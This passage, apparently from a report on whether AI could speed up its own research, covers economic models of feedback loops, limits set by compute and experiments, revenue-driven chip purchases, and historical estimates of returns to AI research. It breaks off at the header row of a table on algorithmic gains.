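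The capability condition depends heavily on μ staying constant, meaning that each doubling of $A$ removes the same fraction of the remaining human tasks, down to the last few. If those last tasks differ in kind, such as deciding what is worth studying, μ could fall and the human limit would return. Automation can also create work for people. Aghion and colleagues mention the possibility, from earlier labour-market research, that new tasks appear as quickly as machines take over old ones. Faster machines can also add to the work in existing human tasks, as happened with code review when it became a bottleneck at Anthropic.

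Tadepalli's model may also be too pessimistic in how it handles superhuman performance. If AI does a task better than any person, the model counts this as a gain in efficiency, equivalent to doing more work of adequate quality. It therefore leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman research taste (the ability to pick the right problems and approaches), which features prominently in some other forecasts.

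### Compute for experiments

Tadepalli's model uses chips only to run AI researchers. It leaves out the compute for training new systems and testing ideas because it addresses the narrower question of when AI thinking can replace human thinking in research. Including the other uses would require a theory of how a laboratory divides its chips among all three, which Tadepalli leaves to later work. So a laboratory could meet both conditions and still run short of compute for experiments, or for training runs large enough to benefit from its new algorithms.

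To see how experiments can limit the loop, let $N$ be all the cognitive labour in a laboratory, human and AI, and let $E$ be its experimental compute. If the two have equal weight and a σ of 0.5,

$$R = \frac{2}{1/N + 1/E}, \qquad \varepsilon_{R,N} = \frac{E}{N+E}.$$

When cognitive labour $N$ and experimental compute $E$ are both 1, one per cent more cognitive labour raises research effort by 0.5 per cent. Because extra researchers mostly wait for results when experimental compute stays fixed, this elasticity falls to 0.09 if cognitive labour grows tenfold and to 0.01 if it grows a hundredfold.

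This can turn an accelerating loop into a slowing one. Suppose that progress at first has a total elasticity of 1.1, with 0.5 from the direct effect of existing algorithms and 0.6 from the core loop. After the tenfold growth in cognitive labour, the core loop contributes only 0.11. The total is then 0.61, well below the threshold of one. (At a σ of 2, the core loop would have strengthened instead.)

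That calculation holds experimental compute fixed, but better algorithms might let the same chips do more useful experiments. Whether they do depends on how large an experiment must be to be informative. Suppose a test must use at least a thousandth of the compute of the final training run to be worth doing, and the laboratory's experimental chips could complete ten such final runs a year. The laboratory can then do at most 10,000 worthwhile tests a year, whether it has a thousand AI researchers or a million. More efficient algorithms do not change that number, because it depends only on how the laboratory divides its chips. If much smaller tests are informative enough, the laboratory can do far more of them.

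Researchers disagree about which case is closer to the truth. Chan and colleagues note that small experiments may reveal little about what works at the largest scales, but that researchers can already extrapolate from very small ones and may well get better at it. The statistical evidence is also inconclusive. Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) finds that compute and labour are strong substitutes under one assumption about experiments and strong complements under another.

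AI could also help a laboratory choose its tests. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems sometimes predict better than human experts which research ideas will succeed. A laboratory that skips more of the bad ideas learns more from the same 10,000 tests. This gain is limited because somebody still has to run the experiments, however well they are chosen.

Benjamin Jones considers what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at all the non-labour tasks in research, while people kept their present tasks. With σ = 0.5 and a third of research spending going to non-labour inputs, progress would speed up 2.25-fold. If AI can do only half of the non-labour tasks, and the rest need things like microscopes, particle accelerators and buildings, the speed-up falls to 1.44-fold. Jones expects superintelligence to do much more for software design, where nearly all the work is thinking,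 than for drug development or particle physics. AI research seems to lie in between, since its experiments are digital but can be very expensive.

### Acceleration in narrow capabilities

Even if these limits don't stop AI research from accelerating, the acceleration could have little effect on anything else. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms from the broad capabilities that raise economic output. Only the narrow ones feed back into the core loop, so only they enter the condition for a self-sustaining acceleration in $A$.

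Broad capabilities accelerate too if enough of each gain in efficiency passes through to them. Their growth rate is the growth rate of $A$ multiplied by the elasticity of broad capability to $A$. If that elasticity falls as $A$ rises, it can cancel out the acceleration. Writing $\mathcal{E}$ for the total elasticity of $\dot{A}$ to $A$ and $C_2$ for broad capability, the condition is

$$\mathcal{E} + \frac{d\log \varepsilon_{C_2,A}}{d\log A} > 1.$$

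Cunningham and colleagues call the second term a superelasticity because it measures how an elasticity responds. Suppose $\mathcal{E}$ is 1.2 and the superelasticity is −0.3. After ten doublings of $A$, the laboratory would see algorithmic efficiency growing four times as fast as at the start. But the pass-through to broad capabilities would have fallen to an eighth of its initial value, so customers would see those capabilities growing half as fast as before.

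The superelasticity could be negative because some skills are much easier to learn by trial and error than others. AI agents can change a piece of training code, run it and quickly see whether the result improved. Chan and colleagues contrast this with fields such as biology, where feedback from the real world may be slower, noisier or more expensive. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, and expect it to favour software, games, mathematics and other areas where answers are easy to check.

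They also admit that their dividing line is too sharp. Mathematics and software are parts of the economy, so an acceleration confined to them would still have large but very uneven effects. Narrow progress could also spread. A system that is good only at optimising benchmarks might discover a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, or to keep learning while in use, and this could quickly help with messier work.

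Even broad intelligence might not be enough to make the whole economy accelerate. Aghion and colleagues consider a superintelligence that makes some tasks infinitely productive while others, such as generating power, are limited by physical laws. If the tasks are complementary, output then depends on the ones that are hard to improve. The economists also note that machines became roughly a hundred billion times faster at computing between 1943 and 2016, but economic growth did not speed up. This shows that an enormous improvement in one essential input can leave total growth at its old pace. The comparison with superintelligence is limited, though, because faster arithmetic could not do most of the tasks that people did, and a superintelligence might.

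Chan and colleagues suggest that society would also have more time to respond if the acceleration were narrow, with AI becoming superhuman in areas such as mathematics or cybersecurity long before it did so generally.

### Temporary growth spurts

AI's skills can be uneven within AI research too. Cunningham and colleagues think AI will very likely help more with some parts of model training than with others, and that this will cause growth spurts, in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls.

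Their example has two necessary processes whose compute costs add up. Since efficiency is the inverse of cost,

$$\frac{1}{A} = \frac{1}{A_1} + \frac{1}{A_2}.$$

Suppose training a model takes 50 units of compute for pretraining, in which the model learns from a huge body of text, and 50 for later training, which teaches it to carry out tasks. AI research makes the later training ($A_2$) more efficient but not the pretraining ($A_1$).

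| Times the later training has halved in cost | Cost of later training | Total cost | Overall efficiency | Overall gain from a further 1% improvement in later training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100 | 1 | 0.50% |
| 1 | 25 | 75 | 1.33 | 0.33% |
| 2 | 12.5 | 62.5 | 1.60 | 0.20% |
| 3 | 6.3 | 56.3 | 1.78 | 0.11% |
| 5 | 1.6 | 51.6 | 1.94 | 0.03% |

The last column is the elasticity of $A$ to $A_2$, which equals the later training's share of the total cost. As that training gets cheaper, the elasticity falls towards zero, eventually by almost one per cent for every one per cent rise in $A_2$. Overall efficiency can at most double, however far $A_2$ improves. The core loop weakens as the elasticity falls, because a better method of later training no longer makes the model that does the research noticeably better.

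A singularity in $A_2$ would not change this. If the cost of the later training halved in six months, then in three, then in one and a half, and so on, it would reach zero after a year, and total cost would fall from 100 to 50 at a steady rate of about 4.2 units a month. Overall efficiency would therefore grow by 4.2 per cent a month at the start of the year and by 8.3 per cent a month at the end, and then stop growing. In month eleven, a chart of the laboratory's overall efficiency would show faster-than-exponential growth and no sign that it was about to stop. The split between the two costs would reveal the approaching limit, since pretraining would by then account for over 90 per cent of the total.

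A spurt can also end because an algorithm nears a natural limit. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that run calculations on a chip. If kernels already use half of what the chip can do, they can improve by a factor of two at most. Other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may have much further to go.

In a related model, Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty treat AI research as apple-picking, in which AI can pick only the apples below a certain height. Labour is abundant in their model, so AI soon picks most of what it can reach, and further gains depend on AI that can reach higher.

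Any of these spurts could resume if AI began to help with the part that was holding progress back. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work whose results take few resources to check, such as making a finished model run faster or getting more out of it with better prompts and tools. They expect less help with designing new architectures, the basic structures of models, because testing a new design takes far more resources.

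## Feedback through revenue, chips and data

A shortage of compute limits the loop only while the laboratory cannot buy more. Better models bring in more money from customers and investors, which the laboratory can spend on chips and data to improve the next model. Compute is then no longer an outside input, because its supply depends on AI progress. The resulting acceleration can be self-sustaining, but it is not a software intelligence explosion because it relies on additional chips.

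*How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, published by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, explains why this loop might be strong. A company with twice the chips can run twice as many copies of its model, which should earn nearly twice as much. It can also train a better model, so that each copy earns more. Revenue could then more than double and pay for more than twice as many chips next time. The argument depends on demand for AI continuing to grow, but it could level off, as demand for electric lights does once people have enough of them. 80,000 Hours expects this loop to play out over five to twenty years, whereas a software loop might take months.

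### Sectors that speed each other up

Davidson and colleagues model several research sectors at once, in what they call an innovation network. Research and automation in one sector make research in the others more productive. For example, better chips speed up software research, and better software helps design chips.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that in both software and chip design a 1 per cent higher level of technology raises the sector's yearly improvement by 0.8 per cent. That is below the threshold of one for a single loop, so neither sector would accelerate alone, and each doubling would take 15 per cent longer than the last. If a 1 per cent higher level in either sector also raises the other's yearly improvement by 0.3 per cent, then a 1 per cent rise in both levels raises each sector's yearly improvement by 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1 per cent. Both sectors then accelerate, and each doubling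 takes 7 per cent less time than the last. If the cross-feedback is only 0.15, the total is 0.95 and each doubling takes longer than the last.

Economists put these numbers in a feedback matrix, with one row for each sector that receives the feedback and one column for each sector that provides it:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.3 \\ 0.3 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The total of 1.1 is the largest eigenvalue of this matrix. Adding up a row gives the eigenvalue here only because the two sectors are alike. Suppose instead that software's own feedback is 0.9 and chip design's is 0.5, with cross-feedback still at 0.3. If the level of technology rises by 1 per cent in software and 0.54 per cent in chip design, their yearly improvements rise by 1.06 and 0.57 per cent. Each is about 1.06 times the rise in that sector's technology, and this common multiple is the largest eigenvalue. Davidson and colleagues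 show that growth becomes explosive if the largest eigenvalue exceeds one.

For two sectors that would each slow down alone, the condition can also be written as

$$m_{12}\,m_{21} > (1-m_{11})(1-m_{22}).$$

The left side is the product of the two cross-feedbacks, and the right side is the product of the amounts by which each sector's own feedback falls short of one. In the first example, the left side is 0.09 and the right side is 0.04. With the weaker cross-feedback, the left side is only 0.0225. If better chips help software but better software does nothing for chips, the left side is zero and the pair cannot accelerate. But a sector close to the threshold needs very little help. If software's own feedback were 0.98 and chip design's were 0.8, cross-feedback of 0.07 in each direction would be enough.

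This may be why the calibration by Davidson and colleagues requires so little automation outside software. In a simple simulation matched to trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation in the other sectors produce a singularity within six years. The simulation also includes an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Full automation of software research is a demanding assumption, and no laboratory has achieved it. Ord's objection to singularities also applies, especially to chip-making, so a more cautious reading is that growth would become extremely fast within about six years.

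### Adding revenue to the core loop

Cunningham and colleagues apply the same eigenvalue condition to a model with five stocks: algorithmic efficiency, data, and the three kinds of compute. The condition simplifies to a sum of three terms, and progress accelerates by itself if the sum exceeds one.

| Term | What it measures | Value in an invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Core loop | How strongly better algorithms lead, through more capable AI, to further algorithms, after allowing for ideas getting harder to find | 0.60 |
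| Revenue spent on training | How much more revenue a more capable model brings in, multiplied by how much the training compute and data it buys raise capability | 0.33 |
| Revenue spent on research | How strongly better algorithms lead to further algorithms through revenue that buys experimental and inference compute, with the same allowance for difficulty | 0.18 |

The example assumes that 1 per cent more algorithmic efficiency or training compute raises capability by 1 per cent, and that 1 per cent more data raises it by 0.1 per cent. One per cent more capability raises both revenue and the yearly gain in efficiency by 0.3 per cent. One per cent more experimental and inference compute also raises that gain by 0.3 per cent, and β is 0.5. The total is 1.11, so progress accelerates, although the core loop alone would fade. If 1 per cent more capability raised revenue by only 0.1 per cent,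 the total would be 0.77. The total reaches 1, the threshold for acceleration, when the effect on revenue is about 0.24 per cent.

The second term involves no new algorithms. A laboratory could in principle accelerate just by buying more chips and data, if those purchases raised capability enough and greater capability raised revenue enough.

Revenue in this model can mean one company's sales or the output of the whole economy. *GATE* (2025), an earlier model of AI automation, describes the loop across the whole economy, where investment buys effective compute, which lets AI do more tasks, and the resulting growth pays for further investment. The loop is easier to start within one company, since it can usually buy more chips without driving up their price. But some of those chips might otherwise have gone to a competitor, so one company's growth can exaggerate how strong the loop is for the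 whole field. The three-term condition also assumes that 1 per cent more revenue increases the amount of each kind of compute and data added each year by 1 per cent. This assumption would fail if chips became scarce.

### The loop through cheaper inference

The basic model assumes that training and running AI models become more efficient at the same rate. Cunningham and colleagues drop this assumption in a separate version, which has one stock of methods for training models efficiently and another for running them efficiently.

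More efficient methods for running models let the same chips support more AI researchers, who can look for further efficiency gains and better ways to train models. More capable models are also better at finding ways to reduce the compute needed to run models. The two stocks therefore behave like the two sectors above, and with own feedback of 0.8 and cross-feedback of 0.3 they would accelerate together. Since this loop needs no extra chips, it could contribute to a software intelligence explosion.

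It is probably weak at present, since METR found that returns to spending more on research agents diminish quickly. If extra AI labour stopped helping with training research altogether, models could get cheaper to run at an accelerating rate without their capabilities accelerating too.

### Who pays for the chips

Revenue at leading AI laboratories has grown about threefold a year, according to estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite, with Anthropic a notable outlier. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), an article on the company's IPO prospectus, reports that its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, 14 times as much as a year earlier. Quarterly growth then slowed from almost 150 per cent in the second quarter to 45 per cent in the third, according to *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B* (Wheatley, 2026). If growth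 continued at 45 per cent a quarter, revenue would still more than quadruple in a year.

Anthropic's revenue was running at about $81 billion a year at the end of October 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026). This figure annualises 28 days of usage charges and a month of subscriptions. The company filing that gives the figure also warns that growth may slow sharply (Ehsan, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, 2026). Mowshowitz thinks growth is probably picking up again in the fourth quarter (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026).

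Fast revenue growth does not show that revenue responds strongly to capability, since capability has been growing fast too. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training compute grows four- to fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency about threefold. Multiplying these gives 12- to 15-fold annual growth in effective compute. If revenue triples in a year, it rises by about 0.4 per cent for each 1 per cent increase in effective compute. This is above the 0.24 needed in the invented example, but it probably overstates the effect of capability, because sales would have grown somewhat even without better models, as more customers adopted the existing ones.

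A better model can also attract investment before it earns any revenue. Cunningham and colleagues say that outside investment finances most of laboratories' spending, and suggest measuring how much a better model adds to a laboratory's budget through either revenue or investment. Investors can speed up the loop beyond what sales alone would allow, but they can also stop it abruptly if they lose confidence.

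Anthropic now relies on investors less than that account suggests, because its sales more than covered its compute costs in the first half of 2026. In the last quarter of 2025, it took in 67 cents for every dollar it spent on computing infrastructure. In the second quarter of 2026, it had revenue of $11.6 billion and compute costs of $5.6 billion, and its operations generated $3.9 billion in cash over the first half of the year, Tully reports. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) attributes $34 billion of the company's $42 billion loss in 2025 to an accounting charge. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic has raised $141 billion from investors and still has $131 billion, although Tully puts its cash and short-term investments at $122 billion.

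Future bills are much larger. Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing capacity and related infrastructure. According to EconoTimes, about $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. The total due by the end of 2030 averages about $106 billion a year. Revenue at October's rate would cover the first year's payments but leave only about $10 billion for everything else. Some contracts require payment even if Anthropic does not use the capacity. If growth stalls, investors will have to cover any gap between revenue and these payments.

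These commitments are a better guide to investment than Anthropic's own capital spending, which was only $482 million in the first half of 2026. Usually, a partner such as Microsoft buys and installs the chips and other equipment, which account for about 80 per cent of a data centre's cost. Tully reports that Anthropic is starting to buy some chips itself.

The total computing power of the world's AI chips is also growing by a factor of about 3.3 a year, doubling every seven months, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. A strong feedback loop from revenue and investment to chips could explain this growth, but so could investor optimism that had little to do with the latest models. The growth rate is therefore not enough to determine how strong the loop is.

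There is much less evidence on data, because there are hardly any estimates of what laboratories spend on it. Cunningham and colleagues think that better filtering of pretraining text may give only a one-time boost. Data for later training may be easier to expand, partly because AI can help design the practice environments in which models learn to do tasks.

### The missing effect on output

The economy-wide loop has little support in the data so far. In a 2026 survey by Ivan Yotzov and colleagues of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent and output by 0.8 per cent over the next three. Cunningham and colleagues, who cite the survey, conclude that AI's measured contribution to GDP is small relative to its capabilities.

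This is compatible with rapid growth at the laboratories, because $81 billion is less than 0.1 per cent of the world's yearly output. Sales also leave out much of AI's value to its users. Cunningham and colleagues cite experiments on how much people would have to be paid to give up AI chatbots, and the results imply benefits well above the companies' revenues. Users keep these extra benefits, so laboratories cannot spend them on chips.

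### Can compute keep growing this fast?

Epoch AI's talk *AI in 2040* put the recent growth of AI compute at about fivefold a year and predicted that it would slow within roughly two years. One reason is that investors are likely to fund expansion in steps, and each step takes longer as projects get bigger. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, investors are unlikely to fund a thousandfold expansion all at once and would prefer to fund tenfold steps, checking the returns after each. If a tenfold step takes one year, compute grows tenfold a year, but if it takes two, growth falls to about 3.2-fold a year. Investors who became more confident could start the next step before the last one had paid off.

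Power and local opposition could also slow construction. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is planning gas-powered data centres and will bear the fuel costs, though the company also mentions risks with pipelines. This suggests that some developers can arrange their own power supply. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Cancellations over the past three years total $85 billion, according to figures from The Economist cited by Cunningham and colleagues. That is less than a tenth of Anthropic's commitments alone, and developers may be able to build elsewhere, but opposition could grow with the number of sites.

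The size of the economy sets a firmer limit. Suppose spending on AI compute is 1 per cent of world output and doubles every year. After six years it would equal 64 per cent of today's output, and it could not double again unless output had grown a great deal.

One of the two main replies is that chips keep improving, so compute can grow faster than spending. According to figures in the 80,000 Hours article, the computing power of a chip rose a millionfold between 1971 and 2011, while investment in semiconductors rose only 18-fold. The other reply is that AI could make the economy itself grow faster. Today a firm can reinvest its profits in more machines, but the economy as a whole cannot buy more workers. If machines did the workers' jobs, reinvestment could expand the workforce too. The article cites an Epoch AI model in which general-purpose robots costing less than $10,000 each raise economic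 growth to 30 per cent a year.

Even so, compute growth would probably slow. Chips' millionfold improvement over 40 years works out at about 41 per cent a year. If that rate continued and spending could grow only as fast as an economy expanding by 30 per cent a year, compute would grow about 1.8-fold a year, compared with 3.3-fold now. For compute to grow faster than that, AI would have to speed up chip research as well, the kind of cross-feedback that Davidson and colleagues model.

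The effect of a slowdown in compute growth depends on how much compute contributes to progress. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that the growth rate of METR's time horizon is proportional to that of compute, so if compute's growth rate halves, the time horizon takes twice as long to double. They estimate the relationship from OpenAI's past models and apply it to OpenAI's forecasts of its compute spending up to 2030. The slowdown delays every milestone, most of all those involving long tasks and high reliability. But the model assumes that progress would stop if compute stopped growing, so it cannot be used to test whether a software intelligence explosion is possible.

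That assumption could be roughly right if new algorithms mostly help in ever larger training runs, because a laboratory would then have little use for them until it had enough chips. Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers may have found such algorithms because compute was growing so fast. A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips would have more reason to look for methods that work well in small training runs, as university researchers already do to some extent.

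## What the historical record says about returns to AI research

Whether a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips could keep speeding up depends heavily on the return to research, r. This is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. Nobody has run the experiment of holding a laboratory's chips fixed, so economists estimate r from a period in which staff, chips and algorithms all grew together.

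### A ratio of two growth rates

In Jones's equation, the growth rate of efficiency is $g_A = \delta R^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$. Taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to time gives the rate at which this growth rate itself changes:

$$\frac{d\log g_A}{dt} = \lambda g_R - \beta g_A,$$

where $g_R$ is the growth rate of research effort. If progress is steady, the two terms cancel, and

$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} = \frac{g_A}{g_R}.$$

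Both rates are easiest to count in doublings per year. If efficiency triples every year (1.58 doublings) while research effort doubles, r is 1.58.

The ratio can misstate r when progress is not steady. Suppose r is 1.2, with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, and research effort has long been doubling every 20 months. Laboratories then start hiring faster, so effort doubles every 10 months. At first, efficiency still grows at its old pace, so the ratio falls to 0.6. It rises to 0.75 after one year, 0.98 after three and 1.11 after five. An economist who measured it in the third year would wrongly conclude that the loop was too weak to accelerate. After a slowdown in hiring, the ratio would overstate r instead.

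This matters in practice because the leading laboratories have added staff rapidly since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Cunningham and colleagues think steady growth is a reasonable approximation for the past, when algorithmic progress was smooth, but do not expect it to hold if feedback from AI becomes strong. Even under steady growth, the ratio gives only λ/β, not the difference λ − β, which sets the pace of any acceleration.

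### How fast algorithms have improved

The most common figure for $g_A$ comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues. They fitted a statistical model to data on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the pretraining compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, which means efficiency nearly tripled each year. The figure is now mainly of historical interest, since it covers only pretraining and the data end before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

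The statistical model also assumes that all laboratories have equally good software at any one time. The laboratories with the most compute may also have the best methods, which makes it hard to separate the effects of compute and methods. Parker Whitfill argued in 2025 that correcting for this could make the estimated growth rate as much as nine times slower. With updated data, the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year.

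Another method is to pick a level of capability and track how much less compute later models need to reach it. This takes fewer assumptions, but there are often only a few models to compare. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. That pair alone would imply that efficiency improves by a factor of $5^{12}$, or more than 200 million, in a year. The example comes from Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, February 2026), which compares the published estimates.

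Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimate an improvement of about 3.5-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues describe this estimate as covering all of training, whereas Ho classes it as mostly pretraining because there is little public data on the compute companies use for later training. Other estimates from 2025 have central values between 6-fold and 20-fold a year.

Ho's best guess for all stages of training is about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. This is higher than the 2024 estimate partly because it includes gains from later stages of training. Early reasoning models alone brought gains on some tests equivalent to using about ten times as much compute. Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy", and the tenfold figure is a judgement, not the output of a statistical model.

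A tenfold gain each year looks suspiciously high. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate the later model would be about a million times as efficient, yet their designs are not that different. Better training data may explain part of the gap, including synthetic data and distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities and needed only 3% of the compute to train. But estimates usually leave out the compute that went into the larger model. A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips would have to supply that compute too, so it could not get all of the measured gain.

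The number of AI researchers a laboratory can run depends on inference, so training efficiency is also not quite the right measure of it. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, which Tadepalli cites, found declines of 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score.

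Falling prices exaggerate the progress in algorithms because they also reflect cheaper chips and changes in companies' profit margins. Developers can also spend more on training to make a model cheaper to run. By one estimate, reducing inference compute tenfold in this way takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute.

*The Price of Progress* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, adjusts the prices of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, for hardware improvement of about 1.3-fold a year. The remaining gain is 3.2-fold a year at a fixed score on a graduate-level science test, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 6.8. That is much closer to the old pretraining figure than to 13-fold. Tadepalli averages this estimate with three training-based ones, giving it half the weight, and gets 2.5-fold a year.

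### How fast research effort has grown

Research effort is harder to define than efficiency, and laboratories publish little about it. OpenAI's staff has grown about 2.3-fold a year since late 2022, and staff across the leading laboratories has grown about 2.4-fold, according to Epoch AI's data. These counts include people who do no research. Across the whole AI sector, research and engineering staff grows by only about 23% a year.

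Compute for experiments has grown faster than staff. The world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimate in a 2025 Epoch AI article that compute spending grows 3.7-fold a year. If we give compute about two thirds of the weight, in line with its share of research spending, and staff the rest, total research effort grows about 3.2-fold a year.

That leaves out the inference compute used to run AI systems that do research. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much of it laboratories use. The amount was probably small until coding agents became common, but OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Staff numbers may therefore have been a fair measure of research effort in 2023 but become a poor one by 2026.

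The choice of numbers matters a great deal, as the values of r in this table show.

| Efficiency gain per year | Effort = staff across the sector (1.23-fold a year) | Effort = staff at leading laboratories (2.4-fold) | Effort = staff and compute (3.2-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 3-fold | 5.3 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| 10-fold | 11 | 2.6 | 2.0 |

With a threefold gain, r is above one if only the leading laboratories' staff count as effort, and slightly below one if compute counts too. Counting the whole sector makes some sense, because laboratories use ideas that others publish, but most people in the sector do not work on the most advanced models. Replacing the threefold figure with tenfold would raise estimates of r about 2.1-fold, because r is a ratio of logarithms, rather than several-fold as Ho expects.

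### Estimates of r by field

Few sources record software research effort at frequent intervals, according to Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, so researchers have looked for usable records in other areas of software. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), by Ege Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, surveys the statistical methods and applies them to several of these areas. For computer vision, Epoch AI measured effort by the number of researchers in the field and compared it with the falling amount of compute needed to recognise images.

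Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, collects many of the results. Tadepalli lists several more, including one by Davidson and Thomas Houlden. The ranges in the table have different confidence levels, so their widths are only roughly comparable.

| Field | r | Range | Method | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | 0.8 | 0.5–1.1 | Statistical fit to progress and research effort | *Estimating Idea Production* |
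| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 | Training efficiency against number of researchers | Epoch AI |
| Computer vision | 1.3 | 0.7–2.1 | Training efficiency against research effort | Ho and Whitfill |
| Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Training efficiency against research effort | Davidson and Houlden |
| Language models | 1.9 | 1.1–3.2 | Training efficiency against research effort | Ho and Whitfill |
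| Learning to play games from less data | 1.6 | not given | Data efficiency against research effort | Epoch AI |
| Linear programming (an optimisation method) | 1.1 | not given | Solver efficiency against research effort | Epoch AI |
| Logic-puzzle solvers (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 | not given | Solver efficiency against research effort | Epoch AI |
| Algorithms of all kinds | about 4 | not given | Median improvement of 28% a year against 7% growth in programmers and graduates | Eth and Davidson |
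| Running AI models | 1.1 | 0.5–2.5 | Pooled efficiency estimates against laboratory staff | Tadepalli |
| AI software as a whole | none given | 1–4 | Judgement based on several fields | Eth and Davidson |

Most central estimates are above one, but most of the researchers' ranges include one. The range for language models, the most relevant field, is entirely above one, though it cannot account for errors in choosing what to measure. The very high values come from fields less closely related to modern AI. Eth and Davidson say their estimate for algorithms of all kinds warrants particular skepticism.

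Eth and Davidson's range of one to four for r also depends on adjustments that nobody has measured well. Better prompts, tools and post-training multiply the gains from better pretraining, which could raise r by up to a factor of two. New capabilities that efficiency figures don't capture might double it again. Eth and Davidson then reduce the range to between 0.5 and 2 for a laboratory with fixed hardware, because past researchers had growing amounts of compute for experiments. Unlike the first range, this final one allows for the possibility that progress would not accelerate.

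r can be above one even when ideas are getting harder to find. In a 2020 study that Cunningham and colleagues cite, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity was falling sharply across a wide range of industries. Keeping up the regular doubling of chip density, for example, took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. But over those roughly four decades, density doubled about 20 times while the number of researchers doubled about four times, which makes r roughly 5. Davidson's estimate for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022 is also about 5, though it may be too high.

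Despite this high r, chip design never led to runaway progress on its own, because better chips did not replace the people who designed them. Returns of one to four in AI software would therefore be unremarkable by the standards of computing, but better AI, unlike better chips, could also do the researchers' work.

### Trends that rise together

None of these estimates can separate the effect of research staff from the effect of compute, because the two grew together. Suppose that every year efficiency triples, training compute quadruples and laboratory staff grow 2.4-fold. If the staff caused the progress, r is about 1.3. If the compute caused it, each doubling of compute brought 0.8 doublings of efficiency and the extra staff contributed nothing, so r would be zero in a laboratory with fixed compute. Both explanations fit the data equally well, so measuring each series more precisely would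 not show which is right.

To separate the effects of staff and compute, economists would need a period when one grew quickly and the other did not. The leading laboratories have had no such period. Their staff records also cover only a few years, while most efficiency estimates cover the decade before, and Tadepalli's main inference estimate uses prices from April 2024 to November 2025. Other inputs, such as changes in researcher quality, are missing altogether. OpenAI and Anthropic also spend billions of dollars on data, and if economists count only staff, they attribute to staff any improvement that comes from this spending.

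### Gains that depend on scale

Researchers can get around the problem experimentally, by training old and new designs at different scales and comparing them directly. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) did this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* to find out where the past decade's gains came from. The 2024 study implied a total gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

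They began by training small language models with and without improvements such as better optimisers (the procedures that adjust a model during training). Most gave less than a twofold gain. Together, all the changes they tested made a modern model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the main type of language model before the transformer appeared in 2017. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, which overstates their combined effect. Including published estimates for better data and other changes they did not test brought the total to 76-fold, leaving a factor of about 290 unexplained.

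The size of the models turned out to matter. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of up to about 20 and 29 million parameters respectively, tiny by current standards, and fitted the curve

$$L - 1.9 = kT^{-a},$$

where $L$ is the model's error in predicting text, 1.9 is the error that no model could remove, $T$ is training compute and $k$ is a constant. The exponent $a$ was 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for transformers, so transformers benefit more from extra compute. Setting the two errors equal shows that the transformer's advantage grows in proportion to $T^{0.39}$, with $T$ now the transformer's compute. Every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the advantage by about 2.4. In the experiments, it was 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance and 29-fold at a better one.

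A transformer without the improvements made since 2017 had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as a modern transformer's. Those improvements therefore help by roughly the same factor at every scale.

Extending the curves to the scale of a large training run in 2023 gives this breakdown.

| Change | Gain at 2023 scale | Does the gain depend on scale? |
|---|---|---|
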